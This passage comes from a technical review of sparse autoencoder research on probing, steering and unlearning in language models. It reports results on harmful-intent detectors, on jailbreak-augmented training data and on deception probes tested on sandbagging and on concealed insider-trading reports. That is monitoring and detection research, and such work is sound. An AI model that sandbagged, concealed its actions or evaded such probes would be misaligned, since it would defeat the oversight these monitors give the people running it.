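SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. The selection procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets in some conditions, but with very little data this was partly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the team broke ties in favour of SAEs. On shifted data, logistic regression did better overall. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, and Smith and colleagues interpret the same results as showing an advantage when labels are very noisy and possibly when data is scarce. The average still seems the better guide, since someone with a new dataset can't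 tell in advance whether SAE probes will do better on it.

The experiment has small biases both for and against SAEs. The team chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which favours the baselines. They also used test scores to decide which SAEs and values of k to carry forward, which favours the SAEs. They repeated the main tests, but not the shifted-data test, on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs of a different design. SAEs did well on a few more datasets there but still had no overall advantage.

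### Early advantages that disappeared

An early write-up of the project reported more favorable results for SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that SAEs work better with very small datasets or corrupted data, but the project's final paper found no consistent advantage in either condition.

Another promising result for SAE probes came from using more than the last token. A team at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines at detecting text about biological weapons. The team took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so that a concept mentioned early would still count. For the baseline, they took the highest value of each number in the raw activation. This was probably unfair to the baseline, because a single number in an activation usually doesn't represent anything, and so neither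 does its maximum over a prompt.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried this pooling on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes on the last token had beaten the baselines only 2.2% of the time. With pooling, they beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. The team then built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. Training adjusts two directions: q, which determines the weight aₜ of each token, and v, which acts as an ordinary linear probe. Adding this baseline lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%, because some of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from reading the whole prompt.

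A more positive study by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) raises a similar question. They used all the latents, pooled over tokens and converted to zeros and ones, and beat their baselines on safety-related datasets, but those baselines used only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting latents to zeros and ones made their own pooled probes worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines. That seems right, and it means nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters.

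### DeepMind's test of harmful intent

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They labeled prompts as harmful based on what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused. To stop probes from relying on alarming words, they added jailbreaks to some prompts and harmless instructions to others. For example, a request to count the words in a dangerous text was labeled harmless.

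They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 out-of-distribution ones. The test examples came from other collections, including one of innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training set.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents were much worse and could not fit even the training data. Using about five latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data and do well on new examples from the same source. But contrary to the team's prediction, these probes did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, while the dense probe hardly changed.

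One possible explanation for the gap between the SAEs and the dense probe was the SAEs' training data. The original SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. Training them further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about equally well.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, x̂, instead of the original activations, x. If the SAEs kept everything relevant to harmful intent, the two kinds of probe should do equally well. On new examples from the original source, the probe on the reconstructions was worse by only 0.0018. Out of distribution, it was worse by 0.048, or 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chat data, so testing only on the original source would have missed most of the loss.

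### The decision to move away from SAEs

After these results, the DeepMind team said it would deprioritise fundamental SAE research for now. It planned to work on other problems, such as studying how two versions of a model differ and studying models trained to be deceptive. It also suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

The team expected to keep using SAEs, especially for exploring strange behaviour in models, and said it might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the main problems. It didn't call SAEs useless or say that everyone should stop working on them. Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also gave weight to other groups' failures with unlearning and steering and to the known defects of SAEs. In the exchange with Marks, a member of the team said the size of the gap suggested that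 the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

One positive result of the experiment was that linear probes worked very well and needed very little compute. The team thought people could already use them to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares linear probes with more elaborate probes and with language-model classifiers for this kind of monitoring.

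### Retests in 2026

In most later tests, latents also didn't beat a good linear probe. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight text-classification datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on SAE latents averaged 94.6% accuracy and probes on raw activations averaged 95.6%. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, both averaged 92.2%. These datasets test performance only on familiar kinds of text.

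New SAE designs haven't changed these findings much. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) say in *Shaped SAEs* that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues, but their results are less clear. Their new SAE beat raw activations on the SAEBench suite when probes could use only a few features, though its gains were marginal on the tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. They also acknowledge that simple methods are highly competitive with SAEs at detecting concepts on the AxBench benchmark.

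*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, and notes that a single SAE latent can carry the topic of a whole document. But it compares SAEs with another kind of dictionary, so it doesn't show whether latents have caught up with dense probes. All of these models are small by today's standards, and the gap might be narrower or wider in the largest models.

### Why the latents did worse

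Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for their result, and different experiments bear on each of them.

The model may have no single unit for harmful intent. The label might depend on many separate concepts, such as violence, illegality and who is asking, combined in a way that no short formula captures. Even a perfect SAE would then spread the label over many latents, while a dense probe could learn the right mixture. The failure of single latents fits this explanation, and deception may likewise be several concepts in a model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved on a baseline by 0.032 AUC, while matching probes to particular kinds of deception after the fact improved on it by 0.108.

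A variant of this explanation is that the model does have a unit, but for a slightly different concept from the one in the dataset. Someone in the discussion with Marks called this other concept "schmarmful intent". An SAE that found this unit would correctly identify what the model represents, but would still do worse on a test that uses the human labels.

Smith and colleagues point out that it would be odd for a dense probe to generalise almost perfectly if harmful intent were merely a vague category that depends on the labeller's values. But the probe's AUC of 0.999 may partly reflect the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), linear probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that only sounded harmful. This was partly because a threshold set on one dataset didn't suit another, a problem that AUC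 doesn't measure. Dense probes may therefore have captured harmful intent less well than 0.999 suggests, though they still did better than latents on the same test.

Another explanation is that the SAE missed the concept, or learned a narrower version of it. The chat-data experiment is good evidence for this, because the extra training changed only the SAE and closed about half the gap. At least that half must have been due to the SAE and not to the way the model represents harmful intent. The "living room" dataset contains an even clearer example. One latent detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French. They then tested the latent on the phrase itself in 15 other languages. It was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French, so it is a latent for "living room" in English.

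Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data, where they knew the true features. The task was to detect whether one feature exceeded a certain strength, and the test data contained combinations of features that never occurred together in training. They gave one method the true dictionary and had it run a new search on each input for a few directions that could reconstruct the activation. This method was about 97% accurate, even with 10,000 features. SAE latents did not consistently outperform raw activations. Keeping an SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with the same kind of search barely improved the results, so the main problem was the directions the SAE had learned.

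A classical method that learned its own dictionary reached 92% accuracy with up to 500 features, against 83% for the linear probe, although it fell behind with more features. This result gives some support to the original hope that a good dictionary would help probes generalise, and is some evidence against Marks's view that even a perfect SAE might not generalise much better than a dense probe. But the researchers built the task around a single true feature, and nobody knows whether harmful intent is a single feature.

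The SAE may also have discarded information that the probe needed. A linear probe on a reconstruction can use every active latent at once, so if the only problem were that harmful intent is spread over many latents, this probe should have matched the one on raw activations. It didn't, which means the reconstruction was missing something useful. The missing information mattered much more out of distribution than on familiar data. But it can't fully explain why single latents did badly, because they did badly even on the training data, where probes on reconstructions did almost as well as probes on raw activations.

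Finally, an SAE may contain the right latents, but the selection method may miss them. Heindrich and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. On the dataset they used for training, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Both were erratic on other datasets, and the linear probe did badly on questions about whether the model would know a celebrity's age. At one layer, the SAE contained good latents for several of these other datasets, but they weren't the ones that had performed best on the training dataset. Using more latents improved the scores on the training dataset but didn't beat the best single latent on the others.

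Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether reading the latents could solve this on three of their shifted datasets. They had one language model describe the top eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance, then dropped the lowest-ranked latents. This raised the AUC on two datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, which recovered only a small part of what the probes had lost on shifted data. The ranking was also unreliable. On the "living room" task, it placed a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent scored highest of the eight on the French prompts.

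Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had more success with a similar idea and no SAE. They trained probes on examples of role-played deception and tested them on other kinds, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and reports that conceal insider trading. Instead of latents, they used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A dense probe scored 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. When they used labelled examples from the new datasets to choose about 15 components, the scores rose by more than 0.2. A few directions can therefore generalise much better than a dense probe, as expected from the original argument for latents. But the components that mattered most to a probe on the training data transferred no better than the dense probe.

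They then had a language model read examples for each component and judge which components expressed deception in a general way, without using any data from the new tasks. A probe on the 19 components it rated highest scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, which closed 78% of the gap to the best choice of components. On sandbagging, the probe scored 0.662 and closed only 25% of the gap. This is close to the experiment Marks proposed, except that a language model did the reading and the directions came from a much older and simpler method than an SAE.

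## Steering with latents, prompts and other methods

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas detecting a concept only involves reading them. It therefore tests whether pushing an activation along a latent's direction affects the output in the way the latent's description suggests. Latents have mostly done worse than simpler methods at steering too, but their scores vary a lot with which latents researchers choose and how they apply them.

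### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

The simplest way to steer with a latent is to add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation at every token:

x′ = x + α m d

Here d is the unit-length decoder direction, and m is the highest value the latent reaches on some collection of text. The researcher chooses α, the steering factor. Multiplying by m puts latents on a common scale, since a value of 20 may be ordinary for one latent and extreme for another. The formula also works for directions that don't come from an SAE.

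Clamping sets the latent to a fixed value c instead. The researcher runs x through the encoder to get the latents' values h, and records the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. They then replace the latent's value hᵢ with c, decode the edited values h′ and add the error back:

x′ = W_D h′ + b_D + e

Without e, the activation would lose everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the output could change even if nobody edited a latent. Adding e back makes most of the terms cancel, leaving x′ = x + (c − hᵢ) d. Clamping is therefore a form of addition in which the amount added depends on how active the latent already is.

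In the small SAE from earlier, the "apple" latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 5 on the activation (3, 4). Adding 10 units of this direction to the activation gives (9, 12). Clamping the latent to 10 adds only the missing 5 units and gives (6, 8). If the latent were already at 12, clamping it to 10 would weaken it, while addition would strengthen it.

### How AxBench scores steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of steering the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using two layers of each model. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model had written most of the labels. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed it.

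To test steering, they had the model respond to 10 ordinary instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. They picked the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and scored the responses to the other five. A language model acted as judge and gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), whether it was related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

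score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response that gets 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency has an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, 2 and 2, so its overall score is 0, even though the ordinary average is 1.33. A response that just repeats the concept's name will also usually get 0 overall, because it is unrelated to the instruction.

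A response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. SAE latents averaged 0.165, and because the lowest nonzero score is 1, at most about one response in six met all three criteria.

### Prompting came first

For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt telling Gemma to work the concept into its answers, and put that prompt before the instruction. Another baseline was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only small additions to a model's weights. Difference in means gets a single direction by subtracting the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, also uses a single direction, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to produce the example responses.

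The team also tested most of the methods as detectors, on text with known labels. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
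| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAE latents scored less than a fifth as high as prompting at steering. The gap was wider on the larger model because prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the latents' score stayed between 0.14 and 0.19.

Much of this gap isn't specific to SAEs. Apart from ReFT-r1, every method that added a single fixed direction averaged below 0.25. Difference in means beat the SAE latent on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, compared with 94.5% for prompting. But a single direction can steer far better than these latents did, since ReFT-r1 also adds just one and scored more than three times as high.

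The concepts may partly explain the poor results for SAEs. Wu and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that the results partly reflect the limits of automatic labelling.

### Good detectors can be poor steering directions

The table has two rows for SAE latents because the other methods had labelled examples to learn from. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues also used those examples to pick whichever latent detected the concept best, ignoring its Neuronpedia label. This raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means. The dictionary already contained decent detectors for most of the concepts, and the labels had pointed to the wrong latents. (The detection test wasn't very demanding, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.)

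The same change did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes have an even larger gap between AUC (0.940) and steering score (0.098).

A probe can detect a concept well and steer badly because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction the concept adds to the activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The concept adds 1 to the first, and something irrelevant, such as the length of the text, adds a varying amount n to both. The activation is then (n, n) without the concept and (1 + n, n) with it. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels n, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But the concept's own effect is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the irrelevant factor. Given enough examples, the difference in means would be (1, 0).

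In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar point about SAEs. They treat the decoder's directions as the learned features because the encoder has to tell concepts apart, so its weights may reflect more than the concept itself. This can't explain why the better-detecting latents in AxBench failed to steer better, because Wu and colleagues already steered with decoder directions.

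Training a vector specifically for steering doesn't guarantee that it will steer well either. Another method in AxBench trained a vector so that adding it to the activations made the example responses more likely. This method scored 0.026, the lowest score of the methods compared.

These results are a problem for ranking latents by general usefulness. Someone who chose a steering method by detection score would prefer difference in means to prompting and think a linear probe nearly as good as difference in means.

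### Latents that drive the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) suggests that latents which detect a concept well often steer badly because few latents both respond to a concept in the input and produce it in the output.

They start with the logit lens, a standard technique that applies the model's final output step to a direction to see which tokens it promotes. This gives a list of 20 tokens for each latent. A latent's input score is the fraction of the tokens it responds to most strongly that are on this list. To get its output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the latent, and compute

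output score = P(amplified) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r/V) p

Here p is the next-token probability of the listed token the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank, and V is the vocabulary size. A latent scores close to 1 if amplifying it makes the model almost certain to produce one of its listed tokens next.

One latent in an early layer responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it a little had no relevant effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer promotes "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. When the researchers amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote about seeing "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

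In a sample of 100 latents from every layer of the two Gemma models, latents with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and latents with high output scores were mostly in late layers. The few that scored high on both tended to promote words that often accompany the latent's concept. For example, amplifying a latent for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

The researchers then removed latents with low output scores. With the strictest threshold, the average number of listed tokens per generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. The improvement also appeared when they used only the later layers, so it wasn't due only to later layers being better for steering.

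They also applied the filter to AxBench's concepts on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But the filter improved the score over their own rerun by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31, where most of the rise from 0.140 came before any filtering. They suggest this was because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's scores are unstable. Either way, small differences between scores from different papers probably don't mean much.

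A bigger problem is that each AxBench concept is tied to one latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept from the average. The filtered SAE score therefore covers fewer concepts than the other methods' scores, which cover all 500. In the researchers' wider sample of latents, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, since a latent that strongly promotes a few specific tokens is likely to have a concrete label like "hair". A fair comparison would rerun the other methods on the same concepts.

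Still, the filter is useful for deciding in advance which latents to try. It needs only one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples.

### Choosing among the latents that work

Latents that pass such a filter still vary in how strongly they must be steered to have an effect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest steering strength at which a latent raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of the 100 latents they tested had this effect, at strengths from 2 to 10. Near the end of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 did not have it at any strength they tried.

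Latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbours usually needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and weaker in most other settings. Khan and colleagues explain this by saying that a push along one direction also pushes along similar ones, which helps if those directions also affect refusal. This explanation is incomplete, because the other latents are part of the SAE and play no role in the model's computation. Adding a given direction has the same effect however many neighbours the SAE has learned for it. More likely, a crowded region of the dictionary indicates a part of activation space that matters for refusal.

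If an SAE splits one concept among several latents, steering with more than one may also help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests including latents similar to a probe's direction for a behaviour, since these steered it about as well as the latents most strongly correlated with it. The paper reports that picking the most correlated latents isn't the best way to steer a behaviour.

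### Finding better labels

AxBench tests whether a latent fits its existing label, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the latents and looked for better labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and physics, where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for a tag whose use across the posts matched this pattern. They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each forum.

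They steered Gemma-2-9B by clamping these latents and adding the reconstruction error back, and scored the results as in AxBench. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared when the researchers looked only at the judge's score for including the concept, so the gap must come mainly from fluency and following the instruction. They call steering with latents "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think it is more useful in research than in products.

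The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts and the researchers didn't rerun LoRA on the new ones. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, possibly because simple tags such as "baseball" are clearer to the model than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and LoRA might have improved too. The team also kept only the best-matching pairs, so it tested the latents on concepts chosen to suit them. The result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well towards concepts people recognise, but not that someone who starts with a concept will find a latent for it.

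In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each concept, though on only five instructions. This contradicts one explanation Jørgensen and Hansen give for their higher scores, which is that they tuned the strength for each latent while AxBench used the same strength for all.

Their results also complicate the explanation based on output scores. Steering got only slightly worse when they left out the output-score filter. Matching latents to tags was evidently enough to find many latents that affect the output, even though the match depends only on when the latents are active. This may be because a tag describes a whole post, so a matching latent has to follow the topic rather than just respond to one word like "primary".

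### Steering towards step-by-step reasoning

Steering can also target how a model answers instead of the topic, and can then be scored by counting correct answers, without a judge. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, tried this with maths word problems on the base versions of the two Gemma models, which don't reliably work through a problem unless prompted to.

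To find a latent to steer with, Xie compared the latents most active at the end of a plain question with those most active when eight worked examples came first. Xie then chose one that appeared only in the second list. Steering at a constant strength made the model write "Since Since Since", so Xie started with a high strength and lowered it to about 1 over the first eight or nine tokens. The main baseline was a difference-in-means vector computed from the same two kinds of prompt.

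The percentages below count a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. GSM8K and SVAMP are collections of word problems.

| Method | GSM8K, 2B model | GSM8K, 9B model | SVAMP, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| Difference in means | 13.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| One SAE latent | 18.9 | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| One added word ("Since" or "to") | 18.4 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
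| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3 | 69.7 | 80.6 |

The latent beat difference in means in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset that Xie tried, one of the better results for latents against another steering method. But adding a single word to the prompt, "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one, worked almost exactly as well. The latent seems to have made the model start its answer in a way that leads into an explanation, and a user can do the same by typing the word. Worked examples did much better than either the latent or the added word.

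The ranking changed again on formatting tasks. Difference in means got the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to produce valid JSON, a structured data format, 97.6% of the time without any instruction. The best single latent reached 43.9%, below the 67.1% from adding the word "JSON" to the prompt. The format may depend on several directions, in which case a single latent would capture only part of it. Xie didn't test combinations of latents.

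### Whether readable dictionaries steer better

Many people hoped that SAEs would be good for steering because their latents are easier to understand than neurons. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring, using concepts taken from each SAE's own latents. Then they compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of SAEs and computes

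τ = (share of pairs where the more interpretable SAE steers better) − (share where it steers worse)

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear link among those with hundreds of active latents.

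Perhaps the correlation was weak only because most latents don't steer at all. To find the ones that do, Wang and colleagues amplified each latent and measured the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, −log p falls by 0.59. They looked for latents with large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on which tokens the latent promotes.

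Selecting latents this way more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. On average, it also beat selection by output score on each model, though not for every SAE design. With one design on Gemma-2-9B, latents selected by output score scored 0.389, while those selected by the new measure scored only 0.143. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

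After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The paper's first version, Wang and colleagues (2025), reported −0.07, but that was for the percentage gain from selection, which is naturally larger for SAEs that start with a low score.)

The interpretability score is an average over a sample of each SAE's latents, while the new steering score depends on a selected few. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE with more readable latents doesn't necessarily contain better ones for steering, but it leaves open whether the more readable of the selected latents steer better. Keeping the best of several groups also adds luck to the steering scores, which would weaken any real correlation. Still, the result is evidence against choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score.

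### What a steering score grades

A steering score depends on the latent, its label, the method used to select it and the operation used to apply it. Some of the experiments above include comparisons that separate these factors.

Wu and colleagues repeated their test using clamping instead of addition. The latents and labels stayed the same, but the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088, so changing the operation alone can nearly halve the average score.

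A latent can also steer well towards something its label doesn't mention. Xie found one that made Gemma write in capital letters 81.6% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a written instruction to do so. Neuronpedia's label for it is about rules and conditions in user agreements. That makes some sense, since these agreements often contain many capitals, but nobody searching the labels for "uppercase" would have found it. AxBench would have graded this latent on whether it made the model write about user agreements.

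Jørgensen and Hansen's method improved steering partly through its choice of latents, not only through its new labels. When they restored the original Neuronpedia labels to the latents it had picked, those latents still steered better than random ones.

Under the usefulness formula, a dictionary is scored by the best method that uses it. AxBench's 0.165 is the score of one method, which relies on an automatic label and adds the latent's direction, so it is better read as a lower bound on what these dictionaries can do. Later work has raised that bound, though partly by testing on more favorable concepts. None of it has matched prompting on AxBench's measure, so prompting is still the better choice for someone who just wants a model to talk about a given concept. These scores don't establish whether the dictionaries contain the right directions, because a low score may be due to the label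 or the operation, and a high one may come from an intervention so strong that it works in a way the model never uses on its own.

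## Removing knowledge and making selective edits

Steering works if pushing along one direction changes the output enough, even if other latents carry the same concept. Removing a concept requires finding every latent that carries it (completeness), because any that remain can still affect the output. Those latents must also carry nothing else (isolation), or the edit will damage other knowledge.

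Feature absorption can make both knowledge removal and selective editing fail. Once the "short" latent has absorbed "starts with S", setting the "starts with S" latent to zero has no effect on the word "short", because that latent was already inactive there. Setting the "short" latent to zero removes the concept, but it also removes the word.

In general, setting a group S of latents to zero subtracts hᵢdᵢ for each latent i in S. If v is a direction that carries the concept, what remains along it is

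v · x′ = Σ hᵢ (v · dᵢ) + v · b_D + v · e, summing over the latents not in S

Completeness requires that this number no longer depend on whether the concept is present. Even zeroing every relevant latent may not achieve this, because the reconstruction error e can contain part of the concept. Isolation requires that the subtracted part contain only the concept.

### Clamping latents for hazardous biology

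In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Google models. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that is a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for Gemma-2B, the older model.

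They measured how often each latent was active on a forget set of texts related to bioweapons and on a retain set of Wikipedia text. They dropped latents that were active on more than about 1% of the retain tokens, ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget set, and kept the top 10, 20 or 50. Whenever one of these latents was active, they clamped it to a fixed negative value. To measure side effects, they tested the model on unrelated questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and measured the rise in next-token loss on ordinary web text.

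They needed negative values because setting latents to zero didn't work. In one case study, they edited a latent for natural selection and adaptation while Gemma-2B answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent at zero, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. At about −20, it gave a particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. If only this latent had carried the knowledge, setting it to zero should have been enough. A large negative value pushes the activation the opposite way, which is closer to steering than to removal. A model that had lost the knowledge would probably be unsure rather than confident in a wrong answer.

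The baseline was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a standard method that fine-tunes a model so that its activations on the forget set move towards a random direction while its activations on other text stay the same. On Gemma-2-2B, clamping lowered the WMDP-Bio score about as much as RMU did. Clamping hurt performance on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way people intervene with them would have to improve a lot.

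They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by keeping the original latents as triggers but pushing along the directions of randomly chosen ones. This worked much less well than using the original directions on Gemma-2-2B, but just as well on Gemma-2B, so the SAE there may have served mainly to detect when to disrupt the model.

The questions are an imperfect test of knowledge. Gemma-2B got 39 of its 172 questions right in every order of the answer options even when the researchers showed it only the options.

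### Clamping only when the topic comes up

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, got much better results by adding a gate. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, picks latents whose average squared value is much higher on the forget set than on the retain set. It then computes, for each input x,

ρ(x) = (tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active) / (all tokens in x)

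and clamps the latents only if ρ(x) is above a threshold. For WMDP-Bio, the team set the threshold so that about 5% of the retain texts exceeded it. A passing mention of evolution in a history question would therefore usually leave the model unchanged.

They tested this on the 522 WMDP-Bio questions that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly in every order. For each method, they reported the setting that removed the most while keeping at least 99% of the accuracy on MMLU:

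| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Clamping without a gate | 59.22 | 99.03 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 99.47 |
| Clamping with a gate | 29.64 | 99.34 |

Guessing would score 25%, so little measurable knowledge was left. Without the gate, strong clamping also removed the hazardous knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy. The gate therefore makes up for poor isolation, because the clamp is usually off when the other information in the latents matters.

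But a gate is a detector, and linear probes on raw activations have usually been better detectors than latents. Muhamed and colleagues compared their method with six others on this task, none of which used such a probe as a gate. The experiment is therefore good evidence for gating, but not for using latents as the gate.

A probe needs labelled examples, so readable latents may have an advantage when there are none. The team also chose 20 latents by searching Neuronpedia's descriptions for biology, without a forget or retain set, and still beat RMU, though they tried several thresholds and reported the best result.

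They also tried a harder case, with the Harry Potter books as the forget set and a fan wiki about them as the retain set. Gating cut the model's score on questions about the books by 94.7% without hurting its score on the wiki. The model's ability to reproduce passages word for word fell by only 44.7%, so the removal was far from complete. RMU hardly changed either score on the books, which makes it a weak baseline here.

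In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on SAE latents to recognise the forbidden topic, instead of clamping latents, and had the model answer "I don't know" whenever the classifier detected it. This lowered a small DeepSeek model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 32.81% to 0%, while the best fine-tuning method lowered it to about 27%. The model's MMLU score fell by only half a point with the classifier.

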